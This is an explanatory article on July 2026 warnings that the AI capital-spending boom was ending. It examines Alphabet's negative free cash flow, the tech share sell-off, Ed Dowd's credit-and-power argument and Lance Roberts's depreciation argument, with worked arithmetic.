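# Warnings in July 2026 that the AI spending boom was ending

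## Alphabet's July 2026 spending plan and the fall in technology shares

The AI spending boom is the steep rise, during the mid-2020s, in spending by a few American technology companies on data centers, chips and networks for artificial intelligence. *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending* (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026) reported that by July 2026 analysts expected Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta to spend about $724 billion that year and nearly $950 billion in 2027. Late that month, several investors and commentators warned that the boom was ending, or that shareholders had underestimated its cost. Two of the most widely copied pieces were by Ed Dowd, a former fund manager at BlackRock, and Lance Roberts, a strategist at the investment firm RIA Advisors. Both reached a large audience through ZeroHedge, a financial news and commentary website, within days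 of a sharp fall in technology shares that followed the quarterly results of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centers, chips and networks. Guidance is a company's public forecast of its spending or results. The hyperscalers are the companies that build and run computing at the largest scale, which here means the four named above and Oracle.

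### Alphabet's second quarter

Alphabet published its results on the evening of Wednesday 22 July. The business had brought in $39.1 billion of operating cash flow between April and June, according to Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report that it files with the US securities regulator. Operating cash flow is the cash that comes in from customers minus the cash that goes out on running the business, such as wages, suppliers and taxes. Over the same three months Alphabet spent $44.9 billion on capex, twice as much as a year earlier. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives free cash flow, the money that a company has left for lenders and shareholders once it has paid for its buildings and machines:

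$39.1 billion − $44.9 billion ≈ −$5.9 billion

(The rounded figures seem to give −$5.8 billion. Search Engine Journal printed the unrounded ones, $39.069 billion and $44.924 billion, which leave −$5.855 billion.)

Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* (2026) reported that this was Alphabet's first quarter of negative free cash flow since Google's stock market debut in 2004, based on figures from FactSet, a financial data company. Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) likewise called it the first in 22 years as a public company. The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026) called it the first "in at least a decade", which is true but understates how rare it was.

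Negative free cash flow does not mean that Alphabet was running out of money. Free cash flow leaves out money from borrowing and share sales, so *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it's never done* (Roytburg, 2026) is not quite right to explain a negative figure as less cash entering the company than leaving it. Alphabet had raised plenty of money both ways, and its cash balance rose by $25.2 billion over the first half of the year. At the end of June it held $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities, although about a third of that was SpaceX shares that it could not yet freely sell.

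Over the twelve months to June, free cash flow was still positive, at $53.3 billion, but it was falling. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals gives about +$10.1 billion for the first quarter, so free cash flow fell by some $16 billion in three months. Higher capex accounts for a little over $9 billion of the fall. The rest came from operating cash flow, which dropped from $45.8 billion to $39.1 billion. One drain on operating cash flow was inventory, which grew from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion over the half-year as Alphabet built up stocks of TPU systems, computers based on its own AI chips, for sale to customers. That cash should come back when the customers pay. However, Alphabet's cash capex was running behind its deliveries. At the end of June it owed $29.1 billion for property and equipment it had received but not yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year before.

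Alphabet spent $28.3 billion buying back its own stock in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026.

### The new guidance

On its earnings call that evening, Alphabet (2026) raised its 2026 capex guidance from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Analysts had expected $187.1 billion, Axios reported. Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion by the end of June, so the new guidance implied $114–124 billion for the second half of the year, or roughly $57–62 billion a quarter. Operating cash flow was below $50 billion in each of the first two quarters. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, told investors to expect free cash flow to "remain under pressure", and these figures suggest that further negative quarters were likely unless the business brought in much more cash.

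Ashkenazi attributed the increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity to meet growing demand. If Alphabet were merely paying in 2026 for equipment it had planned to pay for in 2027, one would expect lighter spending in 2027, but Ashkenazi said that capex would "increase significantly" that year as well. Much of the press treated this as a fresh warning, though she introduced it as something the company had already told investors. The new information on 22 July was the higher range for 2026 and the negative free cash flow.

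### Why profit soared anyway

In the same quarter, Alphabet reported a net profit of $112.2 billion, the largest in its history and about four times the $28.2 billion of a year earlier. Profit and cash flow diverged for two reasons.

A company deducts capex from its profit over the life of the asset, a share each year, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. Alphabet starts charging depreciation only when an asset is ready for use, which for a data center may be years after the first payment. In the first half of 2026, it spent $80.6 billion on capex and charged $13.6 billion of depreciation. This gap is very important to Roberts's argument.

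The bigger reason in this quarter was $98.0 billion of "other income", nearly all of it unrealized gains, which are increases in the value of shares that Alphabet held in other companies and had not sold. Alphabet named SpaceX and "a private company" as the main sources; Fortune (2026) identified the second as Anthropic, the AI developer. SpaceX had gone public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, up from $400 billion as a private company. Under accounting rules, such gains add to profit even though they bring in no cash, and a fall in the value of the shares would reduce profit in the same way.

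After tax, the investment gains added $77.1 billion to net profit, or 69% of the total. Without them, net profit would have been about $35 billion, roughly a quarter more than a year earlier. The underlying business did well on most measures. Revenue rose 24%, and revenue at Google Cloud, which rents out computing and AI services, rose 82%. Operating profit, which excludes the investment gains, rose 30% to $40.8 billion. That was 34% of revenue, up from a year earlier but down from about 36% in the first quarter.

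### The fall on 23 July

Alphabet's main class of shares fell 7.13% on Thursday to close at $317.69, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026). Reports of a 6.9% fall refer to its Class C shares, which carry no votes. An index of the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) lost 4.8%. That was the index's worst day since the tariff announcements of April 2025, and the companies lost about $797 billion in combined value, according to Hedgeweek's *Investors reassess AI trade as ‘Magnificent Seven’ lose $797bn in one day*, which summarized a Bloomberg report. The S&P 500, a broad index of large American companies, fell 1.2%.

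Alphabet accounted for roughly $290 billion of the $797 billion loss in value, or somewhat over a third, based on the share counts in its filing, though the full figure is sometimes quoted as the market's reaction to Alphabet's capex. Tesla fell about 15%, only partly because of AI spending. Its second-quarter profit had disappointed investors, and Sharecast News' *US close* (2026) attributed the weak profit to falling car prices and lower income from regulatory credits, with operating costs up 47%. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also promised heavy investment for the year. Among the other large AI spenders, Amazon fell 4.6%, Meta 3.4% and Microsoft 2.2%, before any of the three had reported its own results.

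Oil prices and interest rates added to the day's losses. Brent crude, the international benchmark, rose 7% to $100.69 a barrel after Iran-backed Houthi militants attacked two Saudi tankers in the Red Sea. Higher oil prices feed inflation, and investors concluded that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was more likely to raise rates. *Weekly Wrap* (2026), from the market news service Briefing.com, reports that traders put the odds of a rise at the following week's meeting at 35.8%, up from 11.8% a week earlier. The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 4.70%, its highest since early 2025. Higher yields tend to hurt technology shares in particular, because much of their value rests on profits expected many years ahead, and those profits are worth less today when safe bonds pay more. They also make it more expensive to borrow for data centers. Roytburg also mentions nervousness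 that week about a new group of strong Chinese AI models that are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters so that others can run them.

The pattern of losses fits worry about the companies paying for the AI boom better than worry about interest rates alone, although rates surely added to the fall. No one can say exactly how much each contributed. A version of the S&P 500 that gives every company the same weight fell only 0.4%, and industrial and healthcare shares rose. A general scare over oil and inflation would normally have spread wider. Rising yields could also cause a narrow fall, because they hit fast-growing technology companies hardest. But chip makers are fast-growing technology companies too, and the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks them, fell just 0.5% that day. Apple, which had stayed out of the race to build data centers, fell least among the seven.

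Much of what hyperscalers such as Alphabet spend on capex becomes revenue for companies that make processors and memory. The PHLX index of chip shares gained 1.2% over the week while the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 2.1%, which *Weekly Wrap* took as a sign that investors still believed in demand for AI hardware. But the weekly gain came from a 5.2% jump on Tuesday, before Alphabet had reported. Chip shares held up on the day of the sell-off, then dropped 4.4% on Friday, even as oil and bond yields eased, leaving the index about 5% below Wednesday's close. The index had doubled in the first half of 2026 and, as Wittenstein and Vlastelica noted, was down 17% for July by the end of that week.

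Professional investors interpreted the fall differently. Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that attitudes to capex had reversed: investors once wanted more of it, but "now it is the less the better". Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, lowered his target for Alphabet's share price but told Roytburg that the market was overreacting. Luria had never objected to the spending, only to the price of the shares. In his view, investors had valued Alphabet as if it would be the only winner in AI when the shares were near $400 earlier in the year, and were valuing it as one of several at about $320. On that view, a large fall in the shares is compatible with the boom continuing for years. The sell-off itself did not reduce any company's capex, and Alphabet had just promised to spend more.

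### When the two articles appeared

Roberts's article, "The AI Capex Bill Comes Due", responds directly to Alphabet, so he must have finished it after the results of 22 July. It appeared in his firm's newsletter, and ZeroHedge republished it.

ZeroHedge republished Dowd's article from his Substack newsletter within days of Alphabet's results and soon after the sell-off. This brought his argument to a wide audience, but he may have written it before Alphabet reported. The article never mentions Alphabet, and the timing of its republication does not establish that it was a reaction to the company's results.

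## Ed Dowd's argument that the spending boom was about to end

Ed Dowd worked in finance for about two decades before he became a commentator. According to Zonebourse, a financial data site, he sold bonds to institutions at HSBC in the early 1990s, researched electric utilities at the investment bank Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette, and led technology research at Independence Investment from 1999 to 2002. He then joined State Street Research as a portfolio manager, moved to BlackRock in 2005 and left in 2012. Dowd wrote in *Welcome to Ed Dowd*, the first post in his Substack newsletter, that he ran a $14 billion growth fund at BlackRock. According to Grabien's *PERSON*, a short online biography, he ran it for ten years. That fits the dates only if the ten years began in 2002 at State Street Research, which BlackRock bought in 2005.

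After leaving BlackRock, Dowd founded an asset manager, OceanSquare, with two former colleagues. He is now a founding partner of Phinance Technologies, an investment firm that bets on broad economic trends and publishes research on death rates.

That second line of work made him famous. In his book *Cause Unknown* (2022) and many interviews, Dowd claimed that COVID-19 vaccines had caused a wave of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. Science Feedback's *Evidence shows that COVID-19 vaccines don’t increase the risk of death* found no support for this. Young American adults got vaccinated fastest between January and May 2021, but excess deaths in that age group fell over the first half of the year and rose most sharply after September, along with deaths from COVID-19. Dowd had not compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, a basic test of such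 a claim. Voices for Vaccines, which campaigns for vaccination, faulted him for using arbitrary ratios in his estimates of harm. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that the boy shown on the book's cover had never received the vaccine and had died of a malformed blood vessel in his brain.

This is a reason to check the figures that Dowd gives without a source, including several in his July article. It does not bear on private credit or power lines.

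### Dowd's earlier forecasts

Dowd had predicted a crash many times before. In a March 2023 interview with Kitco News (2023), he forecast an emergency cut in US interest rates by June, ahead of an implosion in banking. No such cut came, and by August 2024 rates had been at a 23-year high for more than a year. That month he forecast a global financial crisis for 2025, as Golubova (2024) reported in *The countdown is on*. On the Commodity Culture podcast, he said a deep worldwide recession in 2025 could cut the market in half (*'Deep Worldwide Recession' in 2025 Could Cut the Market in Half*). In May 2025 he again warned of a recession and a possible 50% fall in stocks, this time with a bursting AI bubble among the causes, according to The Daily Hodl's *Market Meltdown and Recession Incoming, Warns Former BlackRock Fund Manager Edward Dowd* (2025).

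By the autumn of 2025, AI had become central to his case. Adam Taggart, who hosts a financial interview show, summed up Dowd's view on 20 October as "AI Bubble on the Verge of Collapse". According to the blurb for another interview, apparently from the same year and listed on VoiceRank, Dowd thought AI spending had already peaked. The blurb may exaggerate, but if he did say that, he was badly wrong, because Alphabet's capex doubled in the year to June 2026. An investor who sold chip shares on the October warning would have missed the first half of 2026, when the main chip index doubled.

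Dowd's reasons changed more than his conclusion did. In May 2025 he stressed housing. In October he pointed to weak jobs data, the end of a boost from immigration, and a ten-year bond yield below 4%, which he took as a sign of recession. By July 2026 that yield was well above 4% again, and he was writing about private credit, the electricity grid and the cost of AI to companies. He may have been following the evidence, but his record gives little reason to trust his timing, so the July argument has to be judged on its premises.

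### The July argument

Dowd's *Wall Street’s AI Capex Party* compares the boom to a bar at two in the morning, just before closing. At its strongest, the argument runs like this:

1. Private credit is drying up. This is money that investment funds lend, in place of banks or public bond markets, and AI data centers were supposed to get a great deal of it. Investors are now pulling out of the funds.
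2. Companies are cutting back on AI that costs more than they planned and whose benefits they struggle to measure.
3. Cheap open-weight models push prices down. Dowd's main example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Lower prices mean slower revenue growth for OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers.
4. Power companies cannot add electricity fast enough for the data centers that the technology companies have planned.
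5. AI-related shares make up a very large part of the stock market, at prices that leave no room for disappointment.

Therefore spending on AI slows, and the shares fall quickly once the last willing buyer or lender steps away.

Dowd had set out the credit premise at length in an earlier post that year. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators limited the risks that banks could take, and private funds took over much of the riskier lending. In *Private Credit*, Dowd estimated that the industry grew 50–75% over 2024 and 2025, to between $2.5 trillion and $3 trillion. The loans do not trade on a market and the funds value them themselves, so outsiders find it hard to tell when a loan goes bad. When too many investors ask for their money back at once, a fund can limit withdrawals, which is known as gating. Several prominent funds did this in early 2026, after a few large borrowers went bankrupt.

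Dowd links private credit to AI through a November 2025 estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley. The bank estimated that AI data centers would need $1.5 trillion in outside money and that private credit could supply up to half of it, or $750 billion. By the end of the post, Dowd was treating the build-out as "contingent" on private credit for that half. He had turned an upper estimate of what private credit might supply into an amount that no other source could provide. But borrowers turned away by private funds can still try banks, the bond market or their own shareholders. The July article returns to the more careful wording, "up to 50%".

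In the July article, Dowd also argues that easy credit let data center builders bid up the cost of chips and construction, so that old budgets no longer cover the work. If that is right, part of the growth in capital spending reflects higher prices rather than more computing. Cheaper chips could likewise reduce spending while the number of machines kept rising.

### How the premises depend on one another

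Dowd wrote that "credit markets always end the party", and most of his other premises matter because of their effect on credit. He expected that if cheap rivals slowed the growth of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies would delay their stock market listings and pay more to borrow. Customers who doubt the value of AI make lenders doubt it too. A power shortage makes each project slower and more expensive, so the project needs more money before it earns any.

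Other premises are in tension with each other. Companies that balk at the cost of AI may well use more of it once cheap models bring the price down. Electricity runs short only while customers want more computing than suppliers can power, so the shortage would ease if companies cut back so far that data centers stood idle. A shortage of customers could follow a shortage of power, or the two could exist in different places, but they can't both hold back the same data center at the same time.

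Dowd could be right about a slowdown even if some of his premises were wrong, for example if Kimi K3 disappointed or the grid supplied enough power. A shortage of money, customers or power could slow the growth of spending on its own.

Dowd's case for a fast fall is harder to defend if the boom didn't depend on credit. A company that relies on loans may have to stop building when it can't renew them, whereas one that pays from its own cash can slow down gradually. Colter Lewis' research note *The Capex Cycle* (June 2026) concluded that operating cash flow, not debt, paid for most of the AI build-out. So a private credit freeze would threaten small, indebted builders much more than the hyperscalers. But the hyperscalers had less of a cushion than before, since Alphabet's operating cash flow no longer covered its capex in the second quarter.

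Spending and share prices are also only loosely linked, as Alphabet's fall on 23 July showed, so Dowd could be right about the shares even if he is wrong about the spending.

### Slower growth and falling spending

Dowd's favorite phrase for what was going wrong is that "the second derivative is turning". In calculus, the first derivative of a quantity is how fast it changes, and the second derivative is how fast that change itself speeds up or slows down. He uses the phrase loosely, for a slowdown in the growth of spending. An invented series shows why this differs from a fall in spending:

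| Year | Spending | Increase on the year before | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 176 | 76 | 76% |
| 3 | 264 | 88 | 50% |
| 4 | 330 | 66 | 25% |

Spending rises every year and more than triples over the period, while percentage growth drops from 76% to 25%. Year 3 is a slowdown in percentage terms, but the increase in spending is larger than the year before (88 against 76). Growth slows by both measures only in year 4.

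Suppose chipmakers receive half of all this spending. Their sales rise from 50 to 88, 132 and 165, so year 4 is their best yet. But anyone who bought the shares expecting another year of 50% growth has overpaid, and the price may fall a long way. The companies that sell machinery to chip factories could do worse. Chipmakers buy much of that machinery to expand, so orders depend more on how much spending rises than on its level. The rise in year 4 is a quarter smaller than in year 3, so machinery orders could fall even as chip sales reach a record.

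All of that can happen during a boom, which ends only when spending itself falls. If spending fell from 330 to 250 in year 5, chipmakers' sales would drop from 165 to 125, and they would have factories they no longer needed.

Analysts already expected spending growth to slow when Dowd's article circulated. Their forecasts for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta implied that the companies' spending would grow by about 31% in 2027, which is still fast but far below the doubling that Alphabet had just reported. Dowd's predicted slowdown would differ from the consensus only if it came sooner or went further.

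A later projection comes closer to what Dowd described. At the end of October, Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, reported that the five hyperscalers were expected to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030. Taken literally, those figures mean that spending would grow a little over 25% in 2027 and then stay flat for three years. Chipmakers' sales would reach a record and then stop growing. Shareholders might call that a disaster, even though companies would still be building data centers at the fastest rate in history.

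In the text, Dowd mostly predicts that the build-out will be slower and more expensive than optimists assume, and that its growth might stall. In his headline he makes a stronger claim, that the bar is "about to close".

### Whether electricity would stop the build-out

Dowd, who once researched power companies for a living, argued that existing electricity capacity could not support the technology companies' plans, though this part of his article contains no figures. He wrote that either someone would have to build a lot of new supply, which takes years of permits and construction, or data centers would take power from other users, in the worst case through rolling blackouts. He expected a political compromise between the two, and noted that towns were already resisting data centers over electricity rates, water and land.

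Demand was growing fast. *The Dynamo and the Token*, a trade paper from July 2026, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that US data centers would need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The forecast implies that demand would more than double in two years, growing about 46% a year.

The grid does not normally grow nearly that fast. Before a large data center can connect, the local utility has to study whether its lines and substations can carry the load and build whatever is missing, and someone has to generate the extra power. A developer can often put up the building faster than the utility can do all this. Still, a demand forecast does not show how much demand will go unmet, and some planned projects will be delayed or canceled for other reasons.

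Some evidence suggests that supply was short. Tarry Singh, a technology commentator, wrote that Microsoft could not fill roughly $80 billion of orders for Azure, its cloud service. Singh's title, "Short of Space or Power", does not specify how much of this was due to electricity. By late October, Ma was reporting that data centers had already run into electricity shortages and limited grid capacity, along with a growing political backlash.

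There is much less evidence that the shortage was reducing anyone's capex. Alphabet's finance chief attributed July's higher guidance mainly to capacity arriving sooner, which is hard to reconcile with Dowd's "physical wall", at least for that company. In the same week that Ma described the shortages, Microsoft said its capital spending would accelerate. Scarce power can even raise capex for a while, because a company that cannot get enough from the grid may pay for its own generators. Dowd's claim that power makes the build-out slower and more expensive is plausible, but delays would lower the spending figures while higher costs would raise them.

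Local opposition was similarly limited, because a town that refuses a data center may only send it to the next county. Ma reported that economists at the consultancy Oxford Economics had told clients that a nationwide pause on new projects was unlikely and that federal legislation would come slowly, so state and local governments would have more influence. Data centers cluster in a few regions, and the economists thought elections in Texas, the Southeast and the Midwest would matter most. If several of those states opposed data centers at once, developers would have far fewer places to build.

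Ed Yardeni, a veteran market strategist, accepted nearly everything Dowd had said about constraints but drew the opposite conclusion. In a note that Ma quotes, Yardeni listed financial, physical and political limits on AI investment and called them "healthy for the durability of the AI boom!" Yardeni argued that scarce money forces investors to choose the best projects, which makes overbuilding less likely. The same reasoning applies to electricity. Suppose customers want 100 units of computing and developers would build 130 if nothing limited them. Prices would collapse, and some developers would go bankrupt. If the grid can power only 90 units, developers can sell all of them at a good price, and the unmet demand keeps builders busy the following year.

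This is a good reply to the claim that a power shortage must end the boom, but it assumes that demand holds up. If customers want only 70 units, a limit of 90 does not prevent a glut, so Dowd's premise about companies cutting back matters more than his premise about the grid. The reply also assumes that developers don't buy equipment until they have power for it. Colter Lewis pointed out that short-lived hardware makes up a larger share of the cost of an AI data center than it did of the fiber-optic networks built in the late 1990s. Fiber could sit unused for years until customers needed it, but chips stored in a warehouse until a grid connection is ready lose value to newer ones, and the owner still owes interest on the loan that paid for them.

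Scarcity would therefore help some builders and hurt others. Hyperscalers with secure power and strong finances could charge more for their capacity. Ma reported that neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI computing and often borrow heavily to do so, already faced much higher borrowing costs by October and might have to pull back. Chipmakers would sell fewer chips in the short run. Yardeni also warned that share prices could fall further if any of the constraints got worse. A power shortage could therefore prolong the boom while lowering chip shares, which would make both men partly right.

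### How much of the stock market depended on AI

Dowd's last premise depends on his claims that chip stocks had recently reached 19–20% of the S&P 500's total value and that companies in or near AI made up roughly 45% of it. He gave no source for either figure.

Chip companies' 19.5% share of the S&P 500 was a recent peak, and the figure was probably out of date by the time ZeroHedge's readers saw it. If those companies fell 17% in July, as the PHLX chip index did, and the other stocks in the S&P 500 stayed flat, the share would have shrunk to about 16.7%. This estimate is rough because the two indexes weight companies differently.

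Dowd called the chip figure a record for "valuations", a term that usually means price compared with profit. The figure measures the industry's share of the index, which can grow because its profits grow. His better point is that chipmakers' gross margins, the part of sales left after the direct cost of making the product, were also at a peak. Chipmaking has always gone through booms and slumps. If margins fall back, shares that look reasonably priced on this year's profit will turn out to have been expensive.

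The 45% figure depends on which companies it includes. Dowd had used the same number in his earlier post on private credit, so it is best taken as a rule of thumb. It is plausible on a broad definition. Taggart's notes from October 2025 put the seven to ten largest stocks at 35–40% of the index, and by June 2026 the ten largest had a record share, according to Colter Lewis. Adding the other chipmakers and their suppliers could bring the total to 45%. But that count may include Apple, which had stayed out of the data center race, and it includes all of Amazon's retail business and Google's search advertising. Much less than 45% of the market's value would therefore disappear if AI earned nothing.

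Even so, because the index is so concentrated, trouble in a few companies affects anyone who owns an index fund. If the AI group fell by 30% and everything else stayed flat, the S&P 500 would fall by 13.5%.

By the same arithmetic, if the AI group lost 70% of its value, the rest of the market would still have to drop by about a third to produce the 50% market fall that Dowd had warned of in 2025. That would take a deep recession or a general panic as well as the end of the AI boom.

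### What Dowd committed himself to

Dowd's earlier forecasts gave dates or sizes, so it is easy to see that they failed. The July article is more careful. He wrote that the party "isn't over tomorrow" and that the distance to a real fall in prices was "shrinking fast". He advised readers to protect their capital and to watch credit flows, the building of power supply, price competition from models like Kimi K3, and the second derivative. He didn't give a month for the fall, its size, or the level of spending that would count as the end of the boom. He also wrote that he was skeptical of prices and the current frenzy but did not deny that AI would eventually have value.

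This makes him very hard to prove wrong. If shares had doubled by Christmas, he could have answered that closing time was still approaching. A crash would prove him right only if it came from the causes he listed, since technology shares can also fall because of oil prices or interest rates, as they partly did on 23 July.

Dowd's testable claims are smaller. He expected private credit to provide less money for data centers in the near term, and he thought price competition would probably push the stock market listings of OpenAI and Anthropic into 2027, "if at all". Ma reported that by 30 October Anthropic had filed its prospectus, which showed that its cash flow had turned positive in the first half of the year. The filing does not guarantee a listing, but one would not expect positive cash flow from a company that cheap rivals were squeezing out of the market.

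## Lance Roberts's argument about profits, cash and depreciation

Roberts argued that the boom had made profits look better than they were, because most of the cost of the new data centers had yet to count against anyone's profit. Unlike Dowd, he did not predict that anything would stop the boom. He explained the accounting in an article on Friday 24 July 2026. The next day he discussed what investors should do in *The AI Capex Bill Comes Due*, in the newsletter of his firm, Real Investment Advice.

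Roberts had been uneasy about earnings for months. In May he said on Taggart's interview show that the improvement in the S&P 500's profit outlook came entirely from AI infrastructure and energy. Phillips (2026), in *S&P 500 Other Than AI Infrastructure Is Growing at 0%*, took this to mean that profits in the rest of the index had stopped growing. But Roberts's figures were changes since January in analysts' forecasts for 2027. If analysts predicted in January that a company's profit would grow 8%, and still predicted 8% in May, the change is zero even though they expect the profit to grow. Roberts had shown only that the improvement in forecasts came from AI and energy, though that is still a concern for people who own index funds.

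TheNote's *AI Capex Depreciation Risk Is The Catch To Record Earnings*, a summary of the Friday article under its original title, outlines his case. Profits at S&P 500 companies were growing by more than 20%, and analysts had raised their full-year forecasts, which they normally trim as the year goes on. Roberts thought that the forecasts didn't fully account for future depreciation, and that the market was therefore more expensive than its price of 22 times expected profit suggested.

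Much of his evidence had been public since June. *AI狂潮推高美股盈利，但华尔街警告：巨额折旧成本还没入账*, an article by Bu (卜) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, drew on the Wall Street Journal and gave the same depreciation figure that Roberts used in July. It also quoted the same remark by Todd Castagno, an accounting analyst at Morgan Stanley, who called the period a "golden window" in which everybody looks good.

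### Why the seller's profit comes first

When Nvidia sells chips to Microsoft, it records the revenue and profit immediately. Microsoft has swapped cash for machines of the same value, so it records no expense at first and deducts the cost from its profit later, as depreciation. Axios' *The AI-driven boom in profits comes with some caveats* (2026) points out that the two treatments together can temporarily overstate how profitable the whole system is.

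Suppose a chipmaker sells servers for $100 billion that cost it $30 billion to make. It reports a $70 billion profit immediately. The buyer spreads its $100 billion cost evenly over six years, so it reports $16.7 billion of it in the first year. Together, the two companies show a first-year profit of $53.3 billion before any customer has paid for AI. Over the next five years, the buyer records the remaining $83.3 billion as costs. Without customer revenue, the companies' combined six-year result is a $30 billion loss, equal to the cost of making the servers. They make money overall only if customers pay more than that amount plus the cost of running the servers.

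The yearly charge depends on how long the buyer expects the servers to last. On the same $100 billion order, it is $16.7 billion a year over six years, $25 billion over four and $33.3 billion over three. When the buyer places the same order every year, each new order adds to the charges on the earlier ones. The table assumes a full year's charge in the year of purchase and no resale value.

| Year | Spent that year ($bn) | Charge, six-year life ($bn) | Charge, four-year life ($bn) | Charge, three-year life ($bn) |
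|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 16.7 | 25 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 33.3 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 3 | 100 | 50.0 | 75 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 66.7 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 83.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The charge always ends up equal to the yearly spending. A longer life only delays the day.

The golden window can therefore close without any fall in spending. If the chipmaker in the example earns $70 billion every year, the pair's combined profit, again before any money from customers, drops from $53.3 billion in year one to $3.3 billion in year four and becomes a $30 billion loss by year six. The early boost to reported profits lasts only if orders keep growing. The slowdown in spending growth that Dowd described would hurt reported profits even with capex at a record, unless AI revenue had grown enough by then to make up the difference.

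### The gap between $725 billion and $211 billion

Roberts wrote that the five largest hyperscalers would spend more than $725 billion in 2026, up from roughly $412 billion in 2025, while recording only about $211 billion in depreciation. The rest, over half a trillion dollars, would remain on their balance sheets and reduce profit in later years.

The two totals may not cover the same companies. Bu took the $211 billion from Visible Alpha, a service that collects analysts' forecasts, and the matching forecast for the five companies' capex was about $760 billion. Roberts's $725 billion is almost exactly the figure Wittenstein and Vlastelica gave for four companies, without Oracle. Roberts wrote "north of" $725 billion, so his sentence is still true, but the matching forecast makes the gap about $549 billion instead of $514 billion.

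A larger problem, which led Roberts to understate his point, is that much of the $211 billion is depreciation on servers and buildings that the companies bought in earlier years. Suppose the companies spent all $725 billion on servers with a six-year life, bought them evenly through the year and switched them on immediately. The average server would be in use for half of 2026, and the year's purchases would add about $60 billion of depreciation. That would leave about $665 billion of the year's spending not yet charged against profits, rather than $514 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because buildings last for decades and much of the equipment was not yet running.

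The $514 billion is the growth during 2026 in the companies' stock of costs not yet charged, because they add $725 billion to it and take $211 billion off. If they went on spending $725 billion a year for long enough, depreciation would rise to $725 billion a year too, as it rises to $100 billion in the table. The yearly charge would then be $514 billion higher than in 2026. To keep pre-tax profit where it was, the companies would need about that much more from customers every year, after paying for electricity and staff. That is roughly equal to the $506 billion of net profit that, according to Bu, analysts expected the five companies to earn in 2026. This gives an idea of how much AI has to earn, though the whole increase would take many years to arrive and revenue was rising fast.

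Xtollo's *The bill arrives later* (2026) avoided Roberts's mistake by starting from everything the five companies had spent since 2022. If that spending were depreciated over five years, about $1.1 trillion of it would not yet have been deducted from profit at the end of 2026. The paper described this as a matter of timing, not solvency, because all five companies were increasingly profitable.

In June, Dong's (董) *科技巨头AI烧钱强度已超互联网峰值，折旧将是未来焦点* reported a Morgan Stanley forecast that Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet would charge more than $520 billion of depreciation over three years. Unfinished construction was hiding the effect for now. Oracle was the most exposed, with depreciation rising from 7% of revenue to 28%. LPL Financial's *Imagining the Unthinkable for AI Investors* gives a rougher illustration. If the four largest spenders put $4 trillion into capex from 2025 through 2030,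 half of it for AI, and the AI assets lose 20% of their cost each year, depreciation on those assets alone would be about $400 billion a year.

### What analysts had assumed

Roberts's complaint about the forecasts holds up fairly well. Analysts disagreed far more about depreciation than about sales. The standard deviation of their forecasts for Meta in 2028, roughly the typical distance from the average, was 4% of the average for revenue and 24% for depreciation and amortization. Bu gives several reasons. The companies used to need little equipment, so their past is a poor guide. They also disclose little about where depreciation appears in their costs, choose the useful lives of their equipment themselves, and lease many data centers in ways that keep them off the balance sheet. David Zion, founder of the accounting research firm Zion Research Group, thought the average depreciation forecast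 might be systematically too low.

Forecasts of spending had also risen much faster than forecasts of sales. According to Dong, analysts added about $900 billion over nine months to their forecasts of hyperscaler spending for 2026 and 2027 combined. Some lag would be normal, since new equipment may take a while to bring in revenue. But all the added capex eventually becomes depreciation, whether or not the revenue comes.

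Analysts were more optimistic about cash. They expected the five companies' free cash flow to drop 91% in 2026, to about $16 billion, then recover to $185 billion in 2028 and $387 billion in 2029. In the Friday article, Roberts doubted this V-shaped recovery. According to TheNote's summary, he argued that it depended on a slowdown in capex that nobody had yet seen, and that companies such as Alphabet were still raising their budgets. That is a fair warning. Alphabet's plan to spend more in 2027 made the expected slowdown more important, but it did not contradict the forecasts, because analysts expected capex growth to ease only after 2027.

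### How long an AI chip stays useful

The argument so far takes the chips' useful life as given, but Roberts accepted that its length was the real debate. He wrote that "a GPU is not a railroad", referring to the type of chip that does most AI computing. If the chips wear out or go out of date sooner than managers assume, the costs come sooner and companies have less time to earn the money back.

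Calcalist's *The AI spending surge has a catch* reported that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta assumed their equipment would last five to six years. Elder's *Big tech’s $680bn buy-now-book-later problem* found that they had lengthened the assumed lives of servers and network equipment since 2020, with one exception, Amazon in 2025. Alphabet's extension of a year or two in 2023 raised its expected profit for that year by $3 billion. Amazon, which buys similar machines, shortened the assumed life of some of its equipment because it had seen technology develop faster, especially in AI, according to Fidelity's *Is the AI boom hiding an earnings bubble*.

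Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, made the harshest criticism, calling the understatement of depreciation to raise profits "one of the most common frauds of the modern era". The evidence here does not support an accusation of fraud. Companies publish the asset lives they use, and Roberts was right that spreading the cost of an asset is not improper. Elder made the milder and better-founded complaint that Alphabet and its peers disclose too little about their depreciation for outsiders to judge why they chose a six-year life.

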